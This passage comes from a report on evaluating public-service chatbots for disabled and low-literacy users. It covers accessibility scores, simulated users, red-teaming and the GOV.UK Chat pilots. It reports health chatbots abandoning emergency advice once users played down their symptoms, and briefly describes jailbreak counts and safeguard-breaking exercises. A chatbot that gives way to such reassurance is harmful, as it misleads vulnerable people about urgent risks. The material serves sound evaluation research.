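The average scores, out of 100, look much better than the fault rate. The correlations are between the two Google tools' scores for the same chatbots.

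| Measure | Lighthouse average | PageSpeed Insights average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.861 |
| Visibility to search engines | 88.5 | 89.2 | 0.922 |
| Speed and stability | 75.1 | 66.5 | 0.436 |
| Good coding practice | 70.4 | 85.2 | 0.405 |

Accessibility scores can be about 87 even when most chatbots have critical faults, because each score combines many checks. A chatbot can pass nearly all of them and still have a text box that a blind person can't find. An agency that sets a minimum score should also require that no fault blocks a basic task.

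Rajmohan and colleagues sensibly take the weak correlations as a reason to use several tools. But the strong correlation on accessibility is poor evidence that the scores are right, since PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse itself and the two should therefore agree. They probably differ on speed because they load the page under different conditions.

The study's sample and methods also limit what agencies can learn from it. The researchers found chatbots partly through searches such as "top 10 chatbots in banking" and tested them only in desktop browsers, so the results don't cover chatbots inside apps, such as GOV.UK Chat. When a chat window sat in the corner of a larger website, the Google tools probably scored mostly the surrounding page, because they test a page as it loads.

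Automated tools can confirm that a button has a label but not that the label makes sense to the person who hears it. A sighted tester with a screen reader will notice more, but people who use one every day listen much faster and jump between headings, so they run into different problems. Rajmohan and colleagues acknowledge that software can't replicate disabled people's experience, and the same is true of a language model told to play a disabled user.

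### Advice on language and memory

MITRE's *The Chatbot Accessibility Playbook*, released in December 2021, draws on a review of existing guidance and a small user study run to fill the gaps. The review, *Chatbot Accessibility Guidance* by Stanley, Brink and colleagues (2022), sorts the advice into five categories: content, user interface, integration with the rest of the website, developers' training and process, and testing. *I Hadn't Thought About That* by Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) summarises the review's main advice on conversation as using straightforward, literal language and keeping a single focus. For example, a chatbot helping someone report a change of address would finish that before mentioning another benefit.

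The playbook tells writers to avoid idioms, exaggeration and ambiguous phrases, spell out abbreviations, and aim for a lower secondary reading level. WCAG's reading-level requirement applies only at level AAA, so a chatbot can meet level AA even if its answers are as hard to read as a policy manual. W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* goes beyond WCAG, but meeting the standard doesn't require following it.

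MITRE's *Chatbot Accessibility Playbook* lists W3C's advice not to rely on users' calculations or memory. GOV.UK Chat's winter fuel reply left the pensioner to add up their income. A chatbot that asked for each income in turn and calculated the total would be easier for someone with impaired memory to use, and more accurate.

MITRE's *User Research Checklist* covers work with users before anyone builds the chatbot. Researchers ask people to split the task into three to five steps, then look for a common pattern. They also ask factual questions to learn what people already know, and find out whether the subject is distressing, as death or debt would be. These suggestions suit a benefits chatbot well, since asking people about the winter fuel rules could reveal, for example, that many think only the state pension counts.

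The playbook predates today's generative chatbots, and some of its advice, such as offering a list of valid commands, fits scripted ones better. Teams also fill in the 68-item self-assessment themselves, and no item covers whether the chatbot's answers are right or whether users would notice errors. The first line of the winter fuel reply, for instance, was literal, short and free of jargon.

Some advice may also help one group but harm another. Rizvi and colleagues cite research in which human-like chatbots increased satisfaction for some people, whereas autistic people preferred less human-like ones. Testers can only discover such conflicts by recruiting people from both groups.

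### How blind people check AI output

Most research on whether disabled people notice AI errors concerns blind people and photographs. The results don't transfer directly to benefits advice, because a blind person can read an accessible government web page and knows their own income. They apply more closely when someone who can't read a scanned letter uploads it to a chatbot such as America.gov's.

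Hong and Kacorri sent 12 blind and low-vision people an iPhone with an app that names objects from photos, along with 15 groceries. Participants photographed each item, heard the app's answer and judged whether it was right, then repeated the task. The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors and wrongly rejected about 4% of its correct answers. In the second round they decided faster but did not catch a significantly larger share of errors.

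Participants could feel the difference between a jar and a box, but not between a can of cola and a can of diet cola. Errors in benefits advice can be just as hard to detect if they don't affect anything the person can check. As in the survey of chatbot health advice, asking people to look for mistakes probably raised the detection rate. When interviewed about the apps they normally used, participants most often said they never checked the results. One said, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it."

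Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) about how they check what AI apps tell them. They tried apps on familiar objects, used other senses, compared apps and asked sighted people, choosing carefully whom to ask. Few of these methods work well for official advice. Someone can test a chatbot with a question they already know the answer to, but it may do worse on the one they need answered. Someone who asks a neighbour about a benefit letter has to reveal their own finances. Background knowledge helps blind people catch errors, as it does sighted people. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a participant caught an AI tool's measurement error because they already knew the subject.

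Showing people where several AI answers disagree may help them spot errors. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, gave 15 blind and low-vision people descriptions of nine difficult images and asked them to point out unreliable claims. For each person, three images came with one AI description, three with a list of nine descriptions from three models, and three with a text that combined nine such descriptions and summarised their differences.

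| What people saw | Claims flagged per image | Rightly flagged, total | Wrongly flagged, total | Reliability rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined text and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

The totals leave out matters of opinion and irrelevant comments. With the summary, people flagged nearly five times as many claims as with one description, and a smaller share of their flags were mistaken. This looks better than the general warnings described earlier, which mostly lowered trust. But nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so people had more errors to find, and the experiment doesn't show that the detection rate rose fivefold.

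People who saw several descriptions based more than 90% of their flags on inconsistency. If a government chatbot drafted each answer three times and showed the differences, users might notice a wrong date that appeared in only one draft. If all three drafts left out a rule about rent, their agreement would make the incomplete answer look more reliable. People who saw one description most often flagged it for lacking detail, which suggests that a long, detailed reply that leaves out one condition could also reassure them.

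The main burden of checking text is the time it takes. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who use AI tools for help with computer problems. The participants complained of long-winded or contradictory answers, invented information and instructions that assume sight, such as "click the green button". Earlier research the paper cites found that blind people took 106 seconds on average to navigate search results, compared with about 36 for sighted people.

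Testers can time how long a screen reader user takes to get from a chatbot's answer to the sentence that supports it. If the link opens the top of a long page, the person has to search through the headings. GOV.UK Chat's developers already split pages into passages by heading, so a link could lead to the relevant passage.

### Dementia, intellectual disability and aphasia

Much less is known about how often people with dementia, intellectual disabilities or aphasia (a loss of language, usually after a stroke) notice a chatbot's errors. *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi, 2026) surveyed 286 older people in the UK. Of these, 92 were in the dementia or mild cognitive impairment group, and carers answered for five of them. Only 14% of all respondents used generative AI, while 98% used web search, but more than half of those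 who didn't use generative AI were willing to try it.

The survey recorded opinions without showing respondents any wrong answers. Respondents had also completed an online form, and about 42% had a university degree, so they were probably more at ease with written information than most people with dementia.

*I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 20 disabled people, two of whom had intellectual or developmental disabilities. Many participants distrusted generative AI but used it anyway because they had no good alternative, and they described checking its output as extra work. Asking people whether they trust a chatbot may therefore reveal little about whether they will act on its advice.

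Testers can't simply reuse the methods that work for other groups. In teach-back, for example, people explain an answer in their own words, so testing participants with aphasia this way would partly measure their aphasia. They could instead point to one of several pictures of actions, such as keeping the money, putting it aside or phoning the office. Someone guessing among three pictures will be right about a third of the time, so testers need to ask each person several questions.

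Testers should ask people with impaired memory what they plan to do, first right after the answer and again an hour later. Someone may understand at first that a "No" has an exception, but later remember only the "No". Spoken answers don't solve this problem, because the user can't look back at them. W3C's draft *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026) includes AI voice assistants among the systems that can cause difficulties for people with cognitive disabilities.

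Many people will use a chatbot with a relative or support worker beside them. Testers can run some sessions with the usual helper and some without, and record who notices each error. If only the helpers notice the errors, the chatbot is unsafe for people who live alone.

### How many people to recruit

*Conducting User Research with People with Disabilities*, the US government's guidance for federal agencies, recommends six to eight participants for one-to-one studies, with sessions of about 90 minutes. Agencies should recruit people by what they can do and which assistive technology they use, rather than by diagnosis. They should fix blocking faults before testing, because a screen reader user who can't reach the text box can't start the test. Agencies that plan to ask ten or more members of the public the same questions within a year have to involve the official who handles federal paperwork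 rules, so teams have a reason to limit their studies to nine people.

Research studies often have similarly few participants. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) had eight. *Say It My Way* (2026) had eleven, but each recorded at least 25 uses of an AI app in daily life, which shows more about how people use the app outside a laboratory.

Testers can find common faults with small samples. By the same calculation as for severe errors, testers with eight participants have a 96% chance of finding a fault that affects one user in three, and a 57% chance if it affects one in ten. But those figures assume all eight belong to the group in question. If only two of them use a screen reader, the chance of finding a fault that affects a third of screen reader users is 56%.

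A test with eight people can't show that a chatbot is safe, because even if all eight complete a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, with 95% confidence. Hong and Kacorri's 12 participants detected 49% of errors on average, but the true average could be anywhere from about 29% to 69%, because some people caught far more errors than others. Toronto Metropolitan University's *User Testing* advises against generalising from a few testers, since people with the same disability may use different technology or have different levels of experience.

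Agencies can get more from these sessions by pooling results. If ten agencies each recruited eight screen reader users and showed them the same five planted errors, they would together have the 80 people and 400 answers that gave a margin of under 7 points in the earlier example. Each agency could still spend the rest of the session on its own chatbot and fix the problems its eight participants found without waiting for the others.

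## Simulated vulnerable users and red-teaming

A team may be able to recruit eight disabled people for a study, and each of them will ask the chatbot only a few questions. Simulated users can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Their weakness is that the language model playing them reads and writes fluently, unlike many of the people it has to imitate.

### Building a simulated user

Most simulated tests follow the same steps:

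1. Testers write a profile that sets out the person's circumstances, what they want, how well they read and what they don't know.
2. They give the profile to a language model and instruct it to stay in character.
3. The simulated user and the chatbot exchange messages, often for up to eight or ten turns.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the whole conversation and scores the outcome against the right answer for that person.

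In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India with simulated users. They defined each user's lasting traits separately from the user's current problem, so they could combine five kinds of South African user, such as a parent or a preschool teacher, with 37 situations. One Kenyan profile describes a woman managing her blood sugar who can't afford the brown rice and oats the chatbot recommends. She writes short messages in a mixture of Swahili and English, and may stop replying if the chatbot repeats advice she can't follow. Staff who ran the chatbots compared the simulated conversations with real ones and asked for changes until they found the simulations representative.

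Professionals can also write the profiles, as they did for the ratings of health and finance advice described earlier. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, professionals described each client's risks before filling in 14 standard demographic details. That order may help, because a list of details alone can easily produce a stereotype.

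A label such as "low literacy" gives the model very little information. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions to patients, describes behaviour instead. Its patients with low health literacy misread how often to take a medicine, depend on relatives to interpret documents, and hide their confusion by agreeing.

The judge needs a right answer for each profile. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) wrote a short program for each of 82 New York City benefits and other opportunities in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*. Each program uses the facts about a simulated household to work out whether the household qualifies. Testers can change one fact, such as a child's age, and get the new right answer immediately.

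### A carer who leaves out her wages

Suppose an invented allowance pays £80 a week to anyone who cares for a relative for at least 35 hours a week and earns no more than £200 a week. Testers might write this profile:

| Part of the profile | Content |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Ana looks after her mother all day and cleans offices in the evening for £230 a week |
| Goal | To find out whether she can get the allowance |
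| Language and reading | Speaks Portuguese at home and skips long English sentences |
| What she doesn't know | That there is an earnings limit |
| Behaviour | Mentions her wages only if the chatbot asks about work or money, and agrees when she is confused |

Ana asks if she can get money for looking after her mother. The chatbot correctly replies that she may qualify if she provides 35 hours of care and earns £200 or less. She writes back that she is with her mother all day, every day. The chatbot says she qualifies and gives her the link to apply. If the agency pays her for 20 weeks before it checks her wages, she may have to repay £1,600.

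A tester who sent only Ana's first message would mark the reply accurate and complete, and one who included the wages in the question would probably get the right answer. The chatbot fails only in its second reply, when it answers as if Ana's earnings were under the limit because she hasn't mentioned them.

Testers could run the conversation 50 times, then 50 more times with a second carer who is identical except that she mentions her wages at the start. If the second carer gets the right answer 48 times and Ana gets it 20 times, most of Ana's wrong answers come from not mentioning her wages at the start. Testers also need a third carer who earns £150, because a chatbot could pass the other two tests by telling everyone that they don't qualify.

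The models that Toles and colleagues tested often declared that they had enough information to decide before they had collected all the relevant facts. GPT-4o scored 35.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting households. Its score rose to 55.6 when the researchers had it write a program for each benefit's rules and ask for whatever information the program still needed. Developers have since released much better models. The simulated households were unusually reliable. One of the researchers took the chatbot's place for 39 decisions and got 89.7% right, and the team traced none of the mistakes to a household's answers. Real applicants misremember their income and misunderstand questions, so the test measures how well a chatbot asks questions under easy conditions.

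### Failures after the first reply

Mittal and colleagues found a related failure in more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. The chatbots recognised medical emergencies at first, but backed down when the user played down the symptoms without giving any new information. When a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, the chatbot treated it as an emergency, but after she remarked that babies sleep a lot, it agreed that a few small movements "can be normal". The failure occurred with all three underlying models: ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, which has extra medical training.

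In the Kenyan test, the chatbot initially kept to its advice in only 2 of the 9 scenarios where the user played down the symptoms. After the team changed its instructions and the surrounding software, it did so in all 9. The team made these changes to fix failures in the same tests, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how the chatbot would handle a new excuse. In South Africa, the improved chatbot refused seven times to reassure a parent whose child might have meningitis, but never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon.

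Benefits chatbots could fail in the same way. A pensioner told that the heating payment may have to be repaid might reply, "But it's only a small pension, so surely I'm fine?" Satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal the problem, because in research cited by Mittal and colleagues, people rated replies that agreed with them as better and more trustworthy.

Some of the faults were in the software around the model. In one Kenyan conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, and the session closed when the user sent a polite reply. In another, the software marked a case for a clinician to review and returned the user to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of a person. A benchmark made up of single questions would not test the handoff to a clinician.

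The test software can also introduce errors. In the first three Kenyan rounds, every simulated person wrote from the same WhatsApp contact, so the chatbot carried over context from earlier conversations and addressed a farmer as a new mother. Scores from those rounds are unreliable. Testers should start each conversation with no history unless they are testing the chatbot's memory.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

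Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They collected about 1,000 real English conversations with chatbots on 16 subjects, including health and personal finance. They summarised what each person was trying to do and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o mini. Three models each played two of these users, one with a generic profile ("a human user") and one with a profile written for the task. The seventh was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages.

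The researchers compared eight features of the conversations: what users were trying to do, the feedback they gave, their emotions, the personal information they revealed, their knowledge of the subject, the length of their messages, their wording and their errors. For features that fall into categories, they measured the gap with total variation distance:

gap = ½ × the sum of the differences between the real and simulated shares, ignoring minus signs

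If 60% of real messages and 30% of simulated ones contained no feedback, and the rest contained praise, the gap would be ½ × (30 + 30), or 30 points. A gap of zero means each category has the same share in both sets, and 100 means no category appears in both.

| Who wrote the messages | Words per conversation | Error rate | Gap in personal information | Gap in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.2 | | |
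| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic profile | 418 | 2.1 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, specific profile | 524 | 3.0 | 77.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2, generic profile | 659 | 9.9 | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, specific profile | 2,102 | 6.5 | 91.5 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3, generic profile | 309 | 2.0 | 57.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 3, specific profile | 412 | 2.0 | 89.0 | 25.4 |

The error rate comes from grammar-checking software. GPT-5.2 with a generic profile nearly matched real users' error rate but wrote more than four times as many words, so a similar error rate doesn't make a simulated user realistic. Simulated users also gave much more praise than real users, and most of them wrote messages that a readability formula rated as easier to read.

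The specific profiles widened the gap in personal information for all three models, because simulated users kept mentioning details about themselves. If a tester gives Ana a longer life story, she may mention her wages in the first message, which removes the difficulty the test was meant to create. Her profile therefore has to state what she holds back as well as who she is.

UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, but it had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from a collection used to train it. It was also poor at reflecting how users' emotions change with the subject. The study included only conversations in which the user wrote at least four messages on one task, which leaves out anyone who gave up after the first confusing reply. It also doesn't identify which of the real users had limited English or low literacy. The study shows that simulated users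 differ from fairly persistent chatbot users, and they probably differ even more from people who struggle.

These differences change test results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, using the same customer service chatbot. The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to them fell.

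Simulated users' higher scores would matter less if they struggled with the same questions as people. Bean and colleagues checked this by repeating their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. Simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, compared with under 44.2% for people, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for people. The simulated patients also behaved almost identically to one another. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

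Simulated patients' results barely predicted those of real people. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing an action, real people scored only two or three points higher, and for two of the three models the true relationship could have been zero. Their scores for naming the condition showed no relationship. Real and simulated patients had the same written description, so the difference probably lies in what they told the chatbot and how they used its replies.

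### Imitating someone who reads with difficulty

Low literacy may be especially hard to simulate. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), a paper on understanding charts, points out that a model playing someone with low literacy has no difficulty reading and only produces text that resembles descriptions of such difficulty. People who can't read a chart seldom write about the experience, so the model has few examples to learn from, and it may add signs of poor education that have nothing to do with reading charts.

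The same problem would affect Ana. The model could write her messages in broken English yet understand every condition in the chatbot's replies. A partial solution is to limit what the model sees, for example by showing it only the first two sentences of each reply. That imitates a reader who stops early, but not one who reads to the end and misunderstands.

Checks on simulated users can be weak. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of conversations about health misinformation, three doctoral students in health informatics rated whether 100 simulated dialogues matched their assigned levels of health literacy and belief. Such raters can judge whether a dialogue fits its description, but they may share the designers' ideas about how people with low literacy talk. Demographic details don't guarantee realism. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*,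 gave models profiles based on the Korean census and compared their opinions with national surveys. The simulated citizens often agreed with one another too much and did not reliably reproduce the differences between groups.

The evidence on dialect and age is better. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 40 people for most groups to complete shopping tasks with a GPT-4o customer service agent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the 33.4% comes from only 22 people.

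The researchers compared both groups with one generic simulated user. Success rates with this user differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agency that relied on it would have misjudged the agent's performance most for the group the agent served worst. The researchers didn't test whether a simulator with a profile for each dialect would do better, but they found that telling simulated users to be less polite could reduce the gap for some groups.

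Simulated conversations may also lead developers to fix the wrong things. In a review of 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, the agent was at fault in 49% of the simulated ones but only 24% of the human ones. The human user was the main cause 62% of the time, often through ambiguity or misunderstanding. A public agency has to build a chatbot that can handle both.

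Distress is also hard to simulate because it can build up slowly. Mittal and colleagues cite SIM-VAIL, a framework for testing chatbots in mental health conversations, whose developers found that risks often emerged gradually over many turns. A test in which the simulated user is already desperate in the first message would miss this. None of these comparisons between real and simulated users grouped people by disability or reading ability, so they can't show how realistic a simulated person with aphasia or dementia would be.

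### What simulated conversations can prove

The case for simulation is mainly practical. Mittal and colleagues completed each round of tests in a few hours and estimate that doing the same work by hand would have taken weeks or months. An agency can therefore repeat the whole test every time the supplier updates the model. Simulation also spares vulnerable people from tests that no one should ask them to do, such as finding out whether a chatbot will talk a frightened pregnant woman out of going to hospital.

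The main objection is that a profile contains only the difficulties its writers thought of. Testers who know that rent counts towards the winter fuel threshold will invent a pensioner with a tenant. If they have forgotten another rule, none of their simulated pensioners will test it, however many conversations the testers run. Liu and colleagues also warn that simulation can turn marginalised groups into caricatures. An agency might then improve its chatbot for the caricature and report that it now works well for the group.

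Both sides can be right, because a failure is more informative than a pass. If Ana's message is plausible and the chatbot answers it incorrectly, the error is real whoever typed the message, and an official can confirm it by reading the conversation. A pass shows only that the chatbot can handle a simulated user who was probably easier to help than a real one.

Simulated users aren't always easier, though. Seshadri and colleagues found that on tasks where the agent had failed every time with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with only 39% of the Americans. Part of this pattern is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated attempts each, and extreme results tend to be less extreme in a second test. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat a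 simulated failure rate as an estimate of the real one.

Simulated users are even less suited to measuring the detection rate, because the result mostly depends on their instructions. If the profile makes Ana trust the chatbot, she will believe a wrong answer, and if it doesn't, the model playing her may recognise the error from its training.

### Checking a simulator against real conversations

An agency can find out how far to trust its simulated users by comparing them with real ones:

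1. Collect conversations between the chatbot and people from the group, with their consent, and remove personal details.
2. Divide the conversations at random into two halves. Use one half to write and adjust the profiles, and keep the other for the final comparison.
3. Describe what each person in the second half was trying to do, and have the simulator attempt the same tasks with the same version of the chatbot.
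4. Compare how the two behave, including the length of their messages, their errors and complaints, and how often they give up.
5. Count how often the first message leaves out a fact that decides the answer.
6. Compare how often real and simulated users end up with the right answer, separately for easy and hard tasks.

The fifth step probably matters most for people like Ana. In the medical experiment, researchers read 30 first messages closely and found that 16 were incomplete. A simulator that left out a deciding fact in only 5% of first messages would give the chatbot a much easier test. A sample of 100 real conversations is enough to detect a gap that large, because the margin of error on a share near 50% is about 10 points.

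For the last step, Seshadri and colleagues use a calibration error:

calibration error = the sum over difficulty levels of (share of real conversations at that level × the difference between real and simulated success rates, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose a third of the conversations are easy, a third medium and a third hard. Real users get the right answer 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, and simulated users 90%, 50% and 10%. Both average 50%, so comparing only the averages would suggest a perfect match. The calibration error is the average gap across the three difficulty levels, (20 + 0 + 20) / 3, or about 13 points. Agencies should calculate it for each user group, because a simulator can work well for one and badly for another.

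Real people also differ from one another, which limits how close a simulator can come. Zhou and colleagues had three groups of people attempt every task. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, results and ratings, the groups scored an average of 92.7 for resemblance to one another, and the best simulator scored 76. The team advises testers to run many simulated conversations, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold.

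Testers should also use more than one simulator. Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so an agency that switches simulators could mistake the effect for an improvement in its chatbot. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that the simulators missed some real behaviours and invented others. The paper took first steps towards closing this gap by combining pairs of simulators with different strengths.

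The judge model also needs to be checked. In *Ask or Answer*, a language model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.50 to 0.72, depending on what was being rated. Experts can disagree too. When the Kenyan chatbot referred a woman with vaginal bleeding for clinician review instead of emergency care, the testers rated its response one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. Testers of benefits chatbots can avoid many such disagreements by calculating eligibility with a program, as Toles and colleagues did, and having people grade only the rest.

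### Red-teaming for honest mistakes

Red-teamers usually imitate attackers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces this habit to strategic exercises and US military guidance on cyber security. This history encouraged testers to think of harm as something hostile people cause, a view that leaves out the everyday difficulties of ordinary users.

Testers looking for harm to ordinary users might play a user who agrees with things they haven't understood, or who insists that a rule can't apply to them. This takes different skills from trying to trick the chatbot, as an attacker would. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations run red-teaming, found that red-teamers often have no direct contact with users, which makes it harder for them to argue that harms to users deserve attention.

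One answer is to recruit the public. *Reality Check* (2025) explains that they need no experience of attacking systems and can find failures that experts wouldn't anticipate, such as those that depend on culture or language. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three such exercises, one held alongside CAMLIS 2024 (a conference on machine learning and security), one with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and one as part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

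The American ARIA pilot tested seven applications from five organisations (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot. Under NIST's published instructions (2025), red-teamers had to "break" an application's safeguards, for example by getting a recipe that contained a prohibited ingredient. Ordinary testers, in what NIST calls field testing, planned a meal that suited their own diet.

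Two parts of the pilot would transfer well to government chatbots. First, NIST counted it as a failure when an application withheld information it was allowed to give. Second, NIST asked ordinary testers whether the recipe conflicted with their diet and how likely they were to cook it, then had trained annotators judge the same conversations. Someone with a nut allergy who doesn't know that pesto often contains nuts would report no conflict, but an annotator could spot the error.

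In two of the three example results that NIST published, annotators rated the risk in ordinary use higher than the testers did. For the meal planner, the annotators' score was 3.56 out of 10 and the testers' was 2.03. Errors that testers failed to notice would produce such a gap, but the two groups answered different questions, so the gap doesn't show what share of errors the testers missed. Annotators also had difficulty, saying they couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules in about 15% of their initial judgements.

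NIST's pilot didn't test public services, and its participants weren't choosing between paying rent and appealing a decision. Front-line advisers may be better placed to find failures in public-service chatbots, because they see which misunderstandings cost people money. The housing director who tested MyCity and the LITRG staff who tested GOV.UK Chat were already doing this kind of testing informally. As NIST acknowledges, red-teaming can't show directly whether the failures it finds happen in regular use, and this is true whoever takes part.

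A benefits agency could ask ten advisers to each bring five cases in which an honest client misunderstood a rule. The advisers would play those clients, without trying to trick the chatbot, until it gave the right answer or the client left with the wrong one. Each failure could then become a profile like Ana's, with the missing fact taken from a real case instead of guessed by a designer. Advisers should also help mark the conversations, because they know what such clients usually do next.

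## Public pilots and records of live use

Public pilots test chatbots on real clients with unscripted problems, rather than on advisers acting out clients' mistakes. Few agencies had tested chatbots this way when *Trends and challenges of e-government chatbots* (Cortés-Cediel, Segura-Tinoco and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 52 research papers. Most of the evaluations it covered were small, preliminary tests of prototypes. The pilots of GOV.UK Chat were far larger, and its developers have written about them at length.

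### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

In late 2023, after a trial with a dozen users, the Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to try a prototype. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that of the 157 who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the replies useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts marked a sample of the answers and judged them not accurate enough for GOV.UK.

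Two public pilots followed, one on the GOV.UK website from November 2024 and one in the GOV.UK app in 2025. The Government Digital Service used these methods:

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users and questions | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions | 641 users, 2,670 questions |
| Watching people | 99 remote tests with five timed tasks each; 15 people kept diaries for a week and gave 30 hours of interviews and observation | 12 people observed |
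| Survey replies | 576 | 45 |
| Marking answers | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Studying the logs | 4,764 user journeys, and 29 conversations in detail | All 641 users |
| Answer speed | | 144 people tried four speeds and three ways of showing the answer |

Most of the close observation took place during the web pilot, when the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models. There is much less evidence on how people used the app version, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

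In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, which matches 33 and 29 of the 45 replies. With so few replies, the true figure for usefulness could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%, and the survey leaves out nearly 600 of the testers. Satisfaction was no higher than in 2023, although the answers had become more accurate. Unlike accuracy, speed is directly visible to users. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster ones.

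The team counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot (trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply), roughly one for every 50 questions, and reported that its safeguards stopped them all. By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of such attempts might still succeed, and the count would miss any successful attempt that nobody noticed. Nobody has published a similar count of honest questions whose answers misled people.

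### What counted as accurate

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the chatbot:

- it keeps to the GOV.UK pages it retrieved
- it addresses the question, and handles out-of-scope questions properly
- its facts are right
- it includes every necessary detail
- it performs consistently
- it avoids inappropriate content

Content designers write example answers, and a language model compares the facts in the chatbot's answers with those in the examples. Experts then mark samples by hand. Tax specialists at HMRC scored answers during development.

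Measured strictly against published content, accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. Many of the failures were partial answers, which can still be serious. A reply that leaves out the pensioner's other income would count as one. The headline figure also combines factual accuracy with completeness, which the team measures separately, and gives a missing detail about opening hours the same weight as a missing income limit. These figures come from the team's own assessors and tools, though a minister told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the assessment also included independent evaluation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

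The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions it answers, then of every 100 in-scope questions, 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none. People who write English with difficulty are probably overrepresented in the last two groups. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of their phrasing, so the team had the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. In the 2023 test, the chatbot invented facts mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

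### Who took part

The web pilot was for people who use GOV.UK to run a business. According to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), they reached the chatbot through links on selected business pages and a waiting list. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, counted 30 such pages, including "Set up a business". Everyone in the pilot had therefore already found the right part of GOV.UK.

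Testers in the 2025 GOV.UK app pilot needed an iPhone, because the team distributed the app through Apple's system for testing unfinished software. People who signed up gave their email address, age bracket and type of phone, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app testing privacy notice*. The team could use that information to compare age groups, but it would have had to ask people separately about their language, literacy, disability or digital skill to compare them on those.

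The published findings give no results for any of these groups. They also don't mention research with people who need help to use online services, whom the UK government calls "assisted digital" users. The 12 people observed in the app pilot came from three "user segments", which the team doesn't define. DSIT's transparency record lists data protection and security assessments, but no equality assessment.

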